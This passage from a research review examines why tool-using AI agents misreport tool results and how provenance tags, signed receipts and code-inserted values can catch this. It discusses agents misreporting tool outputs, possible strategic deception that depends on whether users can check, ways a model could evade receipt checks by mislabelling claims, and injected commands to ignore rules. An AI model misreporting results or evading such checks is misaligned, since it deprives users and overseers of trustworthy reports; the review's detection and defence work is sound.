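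Pushing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B along this direction had a large effect. It raised the share of rumours that the model followed from 14% to 76%. Pushing the other way lowered the share of confident claims it followed from 90% to 6%. But a strong push can create activations that never occur in normal use, so the researchers also tried a gentler test. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in authority and swapped the values that the activations naturally had along the direction. For a rumour, the new activations are

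$$h' = h + (z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}})\,s$$

where z is the position of a prompt's activations along s. Everything else about the activations stays the same.

Swapping these values at eight layers closed 68% of the gap between confident claims and rumours in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo-2 7B. Swaps along random directions did almost nothing. With rates of 90% and 14%, closing 68% of the 76-point gap leaves about 24 points. But if the direction accounted for the whole effect of authority, the swap would exchange the two rates, which counts as closing 200% of the gap. By that standard, the direction accounts for about a third of the effect in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo.

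The direction also worked poorly on other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction learned from colour questions closed only 9% of the gap in Qwen, while a direction learned from materials questions closed 57%. But inserting values from the colour prompts along the materials direction closed 68%. Average values for high and low authority did about as well, so the swap seems to transfer little more than a general setting of "high" or "low". Shih and colleagues point out that the models might still share a more complicated representation of authority that this method can't find.

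Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that determine whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. They have focused on attention heads, the components in each layer that draw information from earlier tokens. Earlier work had divided the influential ones into "memory heads" and "context heads". *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found this division unreliable, because a head's effect can reverse depending on how the prompt presents a false claim. When the prompt stated the claim in a single sentence, removing one head from Gemma 2B made the false answer 13 percentage points more likely. When a coherent passage supported the same kind of claim, removing that head made the false answer 17 points less likely. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

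Intervening on more components can also weaken the effect. When Li, Chen and Tong intervened on the most helpful component, the probability of the remembered answer rose from 3% to 12%. Intervening on the top three raised it to 24%, but intervening on the top ten raised it to only 14%. Changing one part of the network alters what later parts receive, so the effects of several changes don't simply add up.

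Heads that seem to favour the truth may only be suppressing copying from the prompt. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) strengthened such heads in two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. This made the models less likely to repeat a false statement from the prompt, as earlier studies had found, but also less likely to repeat the correct answer when the prompt stated it. With the heads at ten times their normal strength, both models gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often wrote "the" or "also" instead. Some heads in Pythia favoured the prompt on one subject and memory on another.

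If something similar happens in agents, a model could misreport a tool result without judging the tool to be wrong. A component that suppresses copying would make the model less likely to repeat the tool's value, whether or not that value was plausible, and the model could then report its own answer instead. Such an agent would also misreport values it had no reason to doubt. In the 491 case, though, the graph shows a strong competing answer, so suppressed copying isn't needed to explain the result.

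*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) found that it was easier to make three models with one or two billion parameters copy than recall. Making a model ignore a false statement took an intervention ten times as strong as making it copy one. The stronger intervention worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and it made the text less fluent. This agrees with the finding that agents usually adopt what their tools return. It also suggests that an answer from memory needs some advantage to override a tool's output, such as the head start that 491 had.

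Whether a model answers from memory or from the context depends heavily on wording. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on false statements about capital cities and similar facts. Rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, whereas Soni's benchmark, which instructed models to report the tool's value, found the reverse. Experiments on capital cities are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will treat its tools.

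### Why finding a representation does not show that the model uses it

If a probe like the one Ye and colleagues trained to identify roles can decode a claim's authority from a model's activations, the activations contain that information. But later layers may not use it, in which case changing it would not affect the output. This could be true of the deception features in the 491 case, where the model may have represented its report as false without that representation affecting the rest of its answer.

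Shih and colleagues could decode authority almost perfectly from a direction in the network, but this did little to predict the effect of their intervention on that direction. They learned the direction from questions about US states and applied it to questions about countries, and the reverse. Swapping values along it changed how often the model followed the prompt by at most 4 percentage points, although authority itself made a difference of 45–49 points. They swapped values at one layer at a time, whereas the successful swaps covered eight, so a broader swap might have had a larger effect.

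Something similar happens when models decide whether to call a tool. According to *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), probes can often read from a model's activations whether it needs a tool, but the model doesn't always act on that information.

Steering has the opposite problem, because a strong enough push along a direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Swapping natural values is a better test, but it can also mislead. When Shih and colleagues added a second direction to their swaps on the colour questions, the effect roughly doubled. They then learned directions from data with shuffled authority labels, and in all 99 attempts these worked at least as well. The second direction clearly influenced the model's choice, but they had no grounds for saying it represented authority.

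Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of their autoencoder's descriptions by intervening. In one experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually answered with an even number. The researchers edited the description of one token to mention a penalty instead of a reward, then changed the model's activations to match the difference between the two descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. A similar test of the deception references in the 491 case would be more informative than further descriptions of them.

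### An experiment to separate error from deception

Smith and colleagues suggest putting a model in closely related situations that differ in what it has reason to believe, and checking whether its behaviour changes. For the 491 case, researchers could give the model many problems with a rigged tool and run several versions of each.

| Change to the setup | If the misreport is a retrieval error | If it is strategic deception |
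|---|---|---|
| The user can see the tool's output | About as many misreports | Fewer misreports |
| The model has a reason to want the user to distrust the tool | About as many misreports | Fewer misreports |
| The user asks exactly what the tool returned | The model answers 492 | The model repeats 491 |
| Researchers suppress deception features before the model writes the number | About as many misreports | Fewer misreports |

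For the first comparison, about 200 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in the rate of misreporting from 20% to 10%. But a lower rate would be hard to interpret, because telling a model that the user can see the tool's output may also make it pay more attention to that output, which would reduce honest errors too. The experiment should therefore include versions that ask the model to copy the result exactly, both with the output visible to the user and with it hidden from them. If visibility still affected the rate of misreporting in these versions, carelessness would be a less likely explanation.

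Training could also produce a habit that depends on whether the user can see the tool's output, if graders punished false reports only when they could see it. To tell a habit from a strategy, the researchers could vary how the model learns that the user can check. The system prompt might say so directly, or the user might mention that a colleague reads the logs. A model acting from habit would probably respond most to cues that resemble its training, while a strategic model should respond to any sign that discovery is likely. The follow-up question in the table has a similar weakness, since a model may repeat 491 to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

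Researchers would need a separate test for what the model recognises after it misreports a result. They could insert the false report into the transcript, as Lindsey did with single words in the experiments on introspection. If the deception features responded just as strongly, they would reflect the mismatch in the text and not any awareness of having caused it. To test whether those features affect what the model does next, researchers would need problems on which it sometimes corrects itself after misreporting. They could then replace the features' values with those from runs in which the tool really returned 491. If the corrections became rarer, the model must have been using the features to correct itself. If nothing changed, the features would do little to explain why it usually stays silent.

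## Whether longer transcripts cause more misreporting

In the 491 case, the model wrote its report right after a tool call, with only two numbers to choose between. An agent on a longer job may write its report dozens of calls after the stock database query, when 1,187 is one figure among thousands. The evidence on whether this leads to more misreporting is mixed, partly because "a longer transcript" can mean three things.

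In a longer transcript, the tool result may be further from the report, or the model may have to pick it out from more text. Both make the tool's figure harder to find but leave it in the transcript. The software may also have replaced the original record with a model-written summary. Engineers call this compaction, and it can remove the figure.

The type of error also matters. An agent that misreports the number of pumps may have failed to find the right value and given the number of valves instead, or it may have replaced the value with the 1,450 it expected. Most long-text studies score only whether the answer is right, so their results don't distinguish the two errors.

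### How competing text dilutes attention

An attention head gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the token with the tool's figure scores 8 above each of n other tokens. Its weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + n}$$

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the weight is about 75% with 1,000 other tokens and 3% with 100,000.

This dilution could favour the model's expectation, because knowledge stored in the network's weights doesn't compete with the transcript for attention. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that attention adds 4w to the score for writing 1,187, while stored knowledge adds a constant 2 to the score for 1,450. If no other number is likely, the chance of writing 1,187 is 1/(1 + e^(2 − 4w)).

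| Other tokens | Weight on the tool's figure | Chance of writing 1,187 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 13% |

As the transcript grows, an estimate in the agent's own notes would lose weight along with the tool's figure. On this arithmetic alone, a longer transcript should favour expectations that the agent never wrote down.

However, this calculation describes one idealised head. Real models have many heads, and the other tokens' scores vary. Training can also offset the effect by increasing the score advantage. Raising it from 8 to 12.6 restores the 75% weight with 100,000 other tokens. Length could therefore cause errors in this way, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

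### Finding a value in a long text

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested 15 models on real replies from services such as hotel booking and company filings. They merged records to make replies of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. As replies grew from the shortest to the longest, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. Merging records lengthens the reply but also adds similar records that the model could confuse with the right one. To test position separately, they kept the reply at 80,000 tokens and moved the record that contained the answer. Models did better when that record came later, closer to the point where they had to answer.

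Kate and colleagues also examined 50 failures by hand. In one common type, the model read the right field from the wrong record, such as the area of a different type of hotel room. The model failed to find the correct value, and nothing suggests that it had expected a particular area. When the researchers cut the replies to the parts needed for the answer, about a twelfth of the text, accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points.

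A model that can find the right text may still use it badly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the facts of a problem and the question. In a separate test, they asked models to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same number as without the filler, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

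Two variations by Du and colleagues help separate the causes. In one, they hid the filler from the model's attention, which kept the distance between the facts and the question but removed the competition for attention. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 hidden tokens, so competition can't be the whole explanation. In the other, they put the facts right next to the question and filled the space before them with blanks. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points, so distance isn't the whole explanation either. Du and colleagues suspect that models handle positions far into a text badly because of how training exposed them to different positions.

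GPT-4o was much more robust. With blanks as filler, it added the numbers perfectly at every length and lost at most 8.5 points on any task. The tasks also required calculation or reasoning, and models mostly kept their ability to recite. An agent that only has to copy 1,187 should therefore lose less accuracy than one that has to add up the stock of ten warehouses.

Newer models also largely avoid the best-known problem in this area. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that models used information worse when it was in the middle of their input than when it was near either end. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, placed two facts at random positions among unrelated sentences and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length from 10,000 to 1 million characters.

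They found that models had more trouble when the question shared few words with the evidence. For example, a model had to work out who can't eat brandade, a fish dish, from a line in which Stuart mentions being vegan. On this harder test, asking several Claude and Gemini models for the supporting line numbers raised their accuracy by 9–19 points at lengths of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, so they could evidently find some of the evidence they otherwise missed. Finding a fact in a long database reply is probably harder than finding a plain fact among unrelated sentences, because the database records resemble each other.

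The number of steps usually grows with the length of the transcript. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tried to separate their effects by limiting how much text agents could see. Performance got worse, which the study takes as evidence that the number of steps causes the decline. But limiting the text also removes information the agent may need, so the result is weak evidence against an effect of length. Hoang's study of a travel agent suggests that length does have an effect, since the agent's tables became less faithful as they grew, not as the conversation went on.

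### Whether the expected answer takes over

Very few studies measure whether length makes a model replace a value it has read with one it expected. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Harnessing the Unseen*. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they collected 300 examples each for which the model consistently gave the same answer from memory. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer and varied only the amount of irrelevant text around it. As the text grew longer, the models answered from memory more often.

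The models also did worse with passages that contradicted their memory than with ones that agreed with it. The difference grew with length and reached 10 points for Llama. Dilution would produce this pattern, but it could arise in two ways. The model might find the passage and override it, or it might fall back on what it remembers because it failed to find the passage. Asking the model to recite the passage, as Du and colleagues did, would help to separate the two.

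Fu, Shahgir and colleagues also changed how the models represent position, so that distant tokens appeared closer. The models then used the supplied passages better, but became more likely to take a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage when they knew the right one. Distance, or at least the model's representation of it, therefore seems to affect how much a model relies on the supplied text rather than its memory. Both models are small and old, and the experiment involved no tools.

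Banerjee and colleagues tested newer models. In a version of their harder test, one fact needed for the answer either agreed with common knowledge or contradicted it. The contradiction lowered accuracy from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for gpt-oss-120b, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash remained highly accurate. These rates combine all the text lengths, so they don't show whether a contradiction lowers accuracy more in longer texts.

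There is much more evidence on cases where the value is missing. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, gave 35 open-weight models sets of fictional business documents and included questions about people, things or details that the documents never mention. Any specific answer to these questions was a fabrication. The table shows each model's lowest fabrication rate across four randomness settings.

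| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

None of the 11 models that Roig tested at 200,000 tokens kept its fabrication rate below 10%. The jump in GLM 4.6's rate doesn't look like chance, because *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier study with the same method, found a similar jump, from 10.2% to 78.6%. But Qwen3 Next's rate barely changed, so a long text doesn't have to cause this much fabrication. Being good at finding facts did little to prevent fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about single documents but fabricated answers to about half of the questions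 that had no answer.

These rates are relevant to an agent whose search returned many records but not the one it needed. They are weaker evidence about the effect of expectations, because the models couldn't have remembered anything about fictional companies, and some of the wrong answers may have been real values from other documents. A longer text contains more of these values for a model to report by mistake.

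### When a summary replaces the record

Replacing a long text with a short one that the model wrote can improve its accuracy. Du and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on school maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of filler. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 67% when it first recited the relevant facts and then solved the problem from that recital alone. This worked because the model could copy the facts accurately, whereas a summary of an agent's work has to leave out most of the facts.

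*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual procedure. When the transcript becomes too long, the agent summarises it or selects parts of it, and from then on works only from the result. The full history may remain in storage, but the model no longer reads it. In the notation of Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, each new summary is

$$M_t = C(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t)$$

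where C is the model that writes summaries, P the original instructions, M_{t−1} the previous summary, H_t the transcript since then, and R_t the latest step. The agent continues from P, M_t and R_t. Whatever M_t leaves out of H_t is lost to it, and a mistake in M_t can pass into every later summary.

Compaction matters more for source confusion than distance or competing text does. In Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair task, models often misjudged sources after a delay, but the original words were still in the conversation for them to check. After compaction, the agent sees a model-written summary in place of the tool's output. "The database returned 1,187" and "stock is probably about 1,450" can both appear in that summary, with no role marker to distinguish them. If the model substitutes the estimate for the database's figure when it writes the summary, leaving only "Pump stock checked: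 1,450", the agent can copy the summary perfectly and still give the user a false report.

*Slipstream* (2026) divides errors in summaries into omissions and commissions. In an omission, the summary leaves out something the agent later needs. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact numbers tend to be lost first. A summary may record that a drug works against several related enzymes but drop the measurements of how well it works against each. An agent that needs one of those numbers may then fill it in from memory. In a commission, the summary adds or changes something. In one of *Slipstream*'s examples, a summary turned a small, targeted change to a program into an instruction to remove a function everywhere.

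Min and Chen measured how much of a summary comes from the tools. They ran an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. They split the resulting 667 summaries into 26,881 entries, and a second model judged whether a tool output or the previous summary supported each entry.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
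| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The summaries evidently preserved the sources of specific details much better than the sources of plans. The high rates at the bottom are less alarming than they look, because the judge didn't count the user's instructions as support, so even an accurate restatement of a request could be marked "unsupported". The judge also tended to reject entries that did have support. But an unsupported claim that is repeated in the next summary can count as supported there.

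The unsupported entries often did harm. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action followed an entry in the summary. No tool output supported the entry in 22 of these cases, and in 3 a tool output contradicted it. Only those 3 entries clearly misreported a tool output. The most common problem, in 15 runs, was a summary that changed the meaning of the task.

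A task from Min and Chen's later experiments shows a similar change of meaning. The user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". But the summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. The agent failed this task in two of three runs.

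Min and Chen then removed unsupported entries from each summary before the agent read it. The table shows success rates on AppWorld and on a benchmark of office work, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Full transcript | Summaries | Summaries without unsupported entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85.3% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
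| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 82.1% | 84.2% | 83.2% |

Compaction lowered success in three of the four comparisons, and removing unsupported entries recovered part of the loss each time. This is better evidence of cause than tracing failures backwards. However, supported entries were correct about as often as unsupported ones (92.2% and 90.6%). The researchers also forced compaction at much shorter lengths than most agents would need, and they measured task success, not the honesty of the final report.

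*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on summarizing an agent's history. It took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts, stopped a successful run partway, and had each model cut the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average. The best summaries, by Claude Opus 5, led to 68.5%. Some of the loss may have nothing to do with the summaries, because the agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed, and a second attempt might have taken longer even with the full history.

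Within each type of task, the length of the history had almost no correlation with success. How the summary presented uncertain information seems to have mattered more. In 57% of the runs where the agent gave up or answered wrongly before using all its steps, the summary presented a tentative conclusion as settled. In one search for a literary critic, the results included many spam pages that presented the question as a crossword clue. The summary by Qwen 3.7 Plus stated as a fact that the critic's name had seven letters. The critic was Chinua Achebe, whose surname has six. The agent found him anyway, but it could not have known from that sentence that the clue came from spam.

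Whether the agent could look again also mattered. In programming tasks, where finished work stays in the files, success rose from 64% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 86% when it came three-quarters of the way through. In web searches, where the evidence was mostly in the transcript, success fell from 53% to 35% between the same two points. Agents in the failed runs nearly always tried to recover information they had lost, and an agent can usually query a stock database a second time. But an agent that reads "Pump stock checked: 1,450" has no reason to do so.

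## Marking where each value came from

An agent that finds "Pump stock checked: 1,450" in its own summary can't tell whether the figure came from the database. It could if the line read "Pump stock: 1,187 (stock database, call 12, 09:14)". The label in parentheses is a provenance tag, which records the tool call that produced a value. Tags may help the agent keep track of its sources. They also let a person or a program compare the agent's report with what the tool returned, and there is much stronger evidence for this second use.

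### One bank balance, marked in three ways

Suppose a user mentions that their joint account held $4,182.30 last month and asks what it holds now. The agent calls the bank's lookup tool, which returns $3,917.45.

The harness already puts a role marker around the tool's whole reply to identify it as tool output. But the agent doesn't copy the marker when it copies a number from the reply into its notes, and even where the marker is present, the model may rely more on the style of the text.

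An agent can copy a label along with each value, as in "$3,917.45 (balance lookup, call 12, joint account, available balance, 09:14)". The call number identifies the original reply, the field name distinguishes the available balance from the overdraft limit, and the time shows how old the figure is. But a model that copies labels can attach one to the wrong number. If it writes "$4,182.30 (call 12)" when call 12 returned $3,917.45, the mistake is arguably worse than an unlabelled one, because it looks as if somebody has checked the figure.

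The software can also keep its own record of each tool call, out of the model's reach, and check the model's answer against that record before the user sees anything.

| Error | Label on the value | Record checked by software |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports last month's $4,182.30 | Caught if the reader looks up call 12 | Caught |
| The lookup returns an empty value and the agent invents a balance | Caught if the reader looks up call 12 | Caught |
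| The agent never runs the lookup and makes up a call number | Caught if the reader looks for the call | Caught |
| The agent swaps two digits and writes $3,971.45 | Caught if the reader looks up call 12 | Caught |
| The agent looks up the savings account by mistake | Visible if the label names the account | Missed if the software compares only the numbers |

A role marker would help with these errors only if the reader had the transcript. In the last row, a readable label does better than an automatic comparison, which would find no mismatch because the tool did return the savings balance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends linking the sources of a call's arguments, the arguments, the output and its later uses in one chain. An investigator could use that record to find the step where the agent picked the wrong account.

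### Receipts for tool calls

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system in which the harness writes a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time and duration of the call, the number of results, and a few facts taken from the output, such as the balance. It also contains hashes of the input and the output. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if the text does. The harness then signs the receipt with a secret key K:

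$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{identifier},\ \text{tool},\ \text{input hash},\ \text{output hash},\ \text{time})$$

HMAC is a standard way of computing a code that nobody can produce without the key. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen. Basu writes that changing the number of results would also invalidate the signature, but the published formula includes neither that number nor the extracted facts.

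The signature probably matters less than the separate record. The checking program looks up receipts in its own store, so an unsigned log that the model couldn't edit would catch the same mistakes. A signature is useful when the agent or an intruder could change the log.

To make the check possible, the prompt tells the model to list its factual claims after the answer, with a category and a receipt for each. Basu adapted the categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the ways people come to know things. The software treats each category differently:

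- For a claim taken directly from a tool, it compares the numbers and facts with the receipt.
- For an inference, it checks only that the receipt contains the premises.
- For a claim that nothing was found, it checks that the tool returned zero results.
- For a claim from a website, it checks that the agent fetched the page.
- It flags any claim without evidence.

If the agent writes that the joint account holds $4,182.30 and cites call 12, the software finds $3,917.45 on the receipt for that call and flags the claim.

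Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an inserted error, 200 of each type. Basu compared the system with the simpler method of asking the model the same question twice and flagging claims that differed.

| Inserted error | Caught with receipts | Caught by asking twice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 38% |
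| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% | 35% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 41% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 52% |
| Inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% | 55% |
| Web source the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 48% |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates in the table average 87%. The two figures should agree, since the types were equally common. The system also wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers. Even that low rate would matter if errors were rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained an error, the system would catch about 45 of them and also flag 38 of the 950 correct answers, so nearly half of its warnings would be false.

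The check took about 12 milliseconds and needed no extra model calls, whereas asking twice took three to five seconds. Basu puts the added cost at zero, although the model has to write the list of claims. Models wrote the list in 85–92% of cases, and the system treats an answer without the list as unsupported.

Basu inserted the errors into otherwise correct answers, so they may be easier to catch than the ones agents make. The system also depends on the model honestly labelling which claims are inferences and which are tool output. A model that labelled every inference as a direct result could often evade that part of the check, but not the comparison of numbers.

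More seriously, checking reports against receipts would miss several of the misreports that follow failed tool calls. The factory agent's query about BOND-1 returned zero rows, so its claim that there were no failures on record would match the receipt and pass. The $32,000 revenue total might also pass, because it was inferred entirely from what is on the receipt.

### What happens when a model retypes a table

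The values need checking only because the model writes them out again. Hoang measured how this rewriting affects the data in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026. The agent received saved results from real flight searches and only had to present them to the user. Hoang ran 50 queries in each of four conditions, for a total of 200 trials.

In three of the conditions, the model wrote the table itself, as formatted text, as a block of structured data, or in a format that its interface enforced. Its errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows, and nothing signalled them. Average fidelity, a score for how many fields matched the original, was 0.87–0.89 for all three formats. Results differed mainly on the longest lists. The model handled these in the enforced format but took 1.5 times as long, while in the other two it silently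 dropped rows or its output broke off.

In the fourth condition, the software sent the flight data straight to the user's screen, alongside the model's text. Fidelity was necessarily 100%, because the data never passed through the model. This method was also 3.8 times faster than having the model write formatted text.

According to the later study, which uses the same scoring policy, a table with the wrong number of rows scores zero for fidelity, however accurate the rest of it is. Six incomplete tables out of 50 would be enough to lower a perfect average to 0.88, so that score doesn't mean the model changed one value in eight. These errors also don't show that the model reported what it expected. A dropped row is a copying failure, although a wrong departure time could be either a copying failure or the model's own expectation.

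The later study, in which Hoang found that agents invent flights when they receive no data, also compared the two designs over whole conversations. In one, the model read all the flights and wrote a new table for each follow-up request. In the other, the software stored the flights, the model turned each request into filter settings, and ordinary code applied them and displayed the rows. Over 24 dialogues, the first design produced the correct table in 45.7% of turns and the second in 92.3%.

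Table size accounted for most of the difference. Hoang gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the first few rows of the same lists and asked for only the afternoon departures, running each size and design 18 times.

| Flights in the list | Correct when the model rewrote the table | Correct when code displayed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

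In the first design, the model had to filter the rows without code as well as retype them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of retyping. The correct answers came from the same filtering code that the second design uses, so a bug in that code would have counted only against the first design. Hoang, who works for the company that runs the agent, checked by hand all 99 failures in a related set of tests on table size. In 96 of them, nearly every value was right, but the table had the wrong set of rows.

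After a wrong table, the agent's next table was also wrong 72% of the time, compared with 31% after a correct one. In one conversation, the agent showed 55 of 74 flights and then, when the user asked for afternoon departures, filtered its own incomplete table. It returned 45 flights, though only 11 left in the afternoon. The second design goes back to the stored flights at every turn, so it can't carry over an error from an earlier table. Wrong filter settings caused 22 of its 26 failures. When a search returned no flights, it showed an empty table.

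### Letting code insert the value

The same principle can apply within a sentence. The model writes "Your joint account holds {joint.available}", and ordinary code replaces the name in braces with $3,917.45. The model can't swap the digits or write last month's balance there.

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*. In summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. Matching the values in an ordinary summary to fields afterwards found the right field only 35–46% of the time, probably because many statistics in a game have the same value. People also checked the texts 20% faster on average when they could see which field each number came from. At most 4% of texts contained a reference that the code couldn't fill in, but the reader would see "undefined"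 there instead of a plausible number.

Their test closest to measuring substitution showed little benefit from references. They gave GPT-3.5 data about famous scientists, some of it changed to contradict the historical record, and asked for obituaries. The obituaries matched the data on 71.8% of questions with references and 69.1% without. When the prompt included two examples, the figures were 78.6% with references and 79.3% without. References may still prevent substitution where the model uses them, because the score also falls when an obituary leaves out facts, and the model could write facts directly instead of referring to them.

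*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) deals with the numbers a model still writes directly. The model attaches an identifier to each number it took from a tool, and the software that displays the answer compares the number with the stored value. The software marks matching numbers as verified, adds a warning to mismatches, and leaves numbers without an identifier unmarked. Because the software adds the verification mark, the model can't obtain one by writing "verified" or a tick.

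How closely a number must match its source has to suit the subject. A bank balance, for example, should match to the cent. In Solatorio's example, the World Bank's stored figure for growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.69201612823412%. A model wrote 5.69%, which triggered a warning because the rule required an exact match. If the rule had allowed rounding to whole numbers, 6% would have passed.

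Neither method ensures that the number belongs in its sentence. If the model references the savings balance in a sentence about the joint account, the code will insert it. The surrounding words can also be wrong, as when the model writes "your balance has risen to $3,917.45" when it hasn't risen.

### Whether models pay attention to tags

A model processes a tag in the transcript like any other text and may ignore it. Source labels helped models only slightly in Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair task, as did reliability labels for agents in Yang and colleagues' search tests.

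Hoang describes a small pilot with more encouraging results. When the conversation began with a finished answer and a table of flights, the agent answered the next request in all five runs by inventing a number of matching flights without using its filter tool, despite a strongly worded rule against this. When the conversation began with the tool calls that had produced the table, the agent used the tool in all five runs. Showing the model how a value was produced may therefore work better than telling it to respect the value, but ten runs with one model on one route are very little evidence.

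Another approach is to build the source into the way the network represents each token. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, did this for instructions and data. Each token enters a language model as a long list of numbers, its embedding. For tokens in the data, they split the list into pairs and rotated each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow (-x_2, x_1)$$

With this rotation, the network represents the word "transfer" in a customer's email differently from the same word in the operator's instructions, starting at the first layer. After fine-tuning, Zverev and colleagues tested whether models obeyed an unrelated command when it appeared in the instructions but not when it appeared in the other text. Models with the rotation scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than models that relied on special markers and an explanation in the prompt. An earlier method, which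 adds a learned set of numbers to the embeddings instead of rotating them, did not consistently improve on markers.

This is good evidence that a separate representation helps a model decide which text to obey. The experiments don't test whether it also helps a model remember which number came from a tool. The method also has only two categories, and it would need more to distinguish the tool's $3,917.45 from the user's $4,182.30 or from a figure in the agent's own notes. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could provide more categories, but they didn't try any.

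A model trained to use role markers may instead learn a shortcut that only happens to match the roles in its training data. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes such shortcuts in fine-tuned models and reports better results from a method that changes how the model represents token positions. This paper, too, tests whose instructions a model follows, for example by inserting a command to ignore the rules into either the user's message or the operator's prompt.

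### Conclusions that rest on several results

Many statements in a report have more than one source. "You have $9,417.45 in total" might depend on two lookups and a sum, and "you can afford the new boiler" also depends on a price and a judgement about how much to keep in reserve.

Sums are easy to mark because the model can name both balances and let code add them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' references already allow simple calculations, but Solatorio's method so far covers only single stored values. For judgements, a tag can list the evidence and label the conclusion as an inference, but software can't look up whether the conclusion is right.

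Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to do this for questions about images. For each sentence in its answer, the model names the tool calls that support it, gives the relevant evidence, and states whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that evidence. The reward during reinforcement learning was

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} \times R_{\text{trace}} \times (w_0 + w_{\text{cite}} R_{\text{cite}})$$

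where R_answer is 1 for a correct answer and R_trace is 1 only if every citation passes the checks. R_cite is the share of tool calls that the answer validly cites, and the w's are fixed weights. A correct answer with one invented citation therefore earns nothing.

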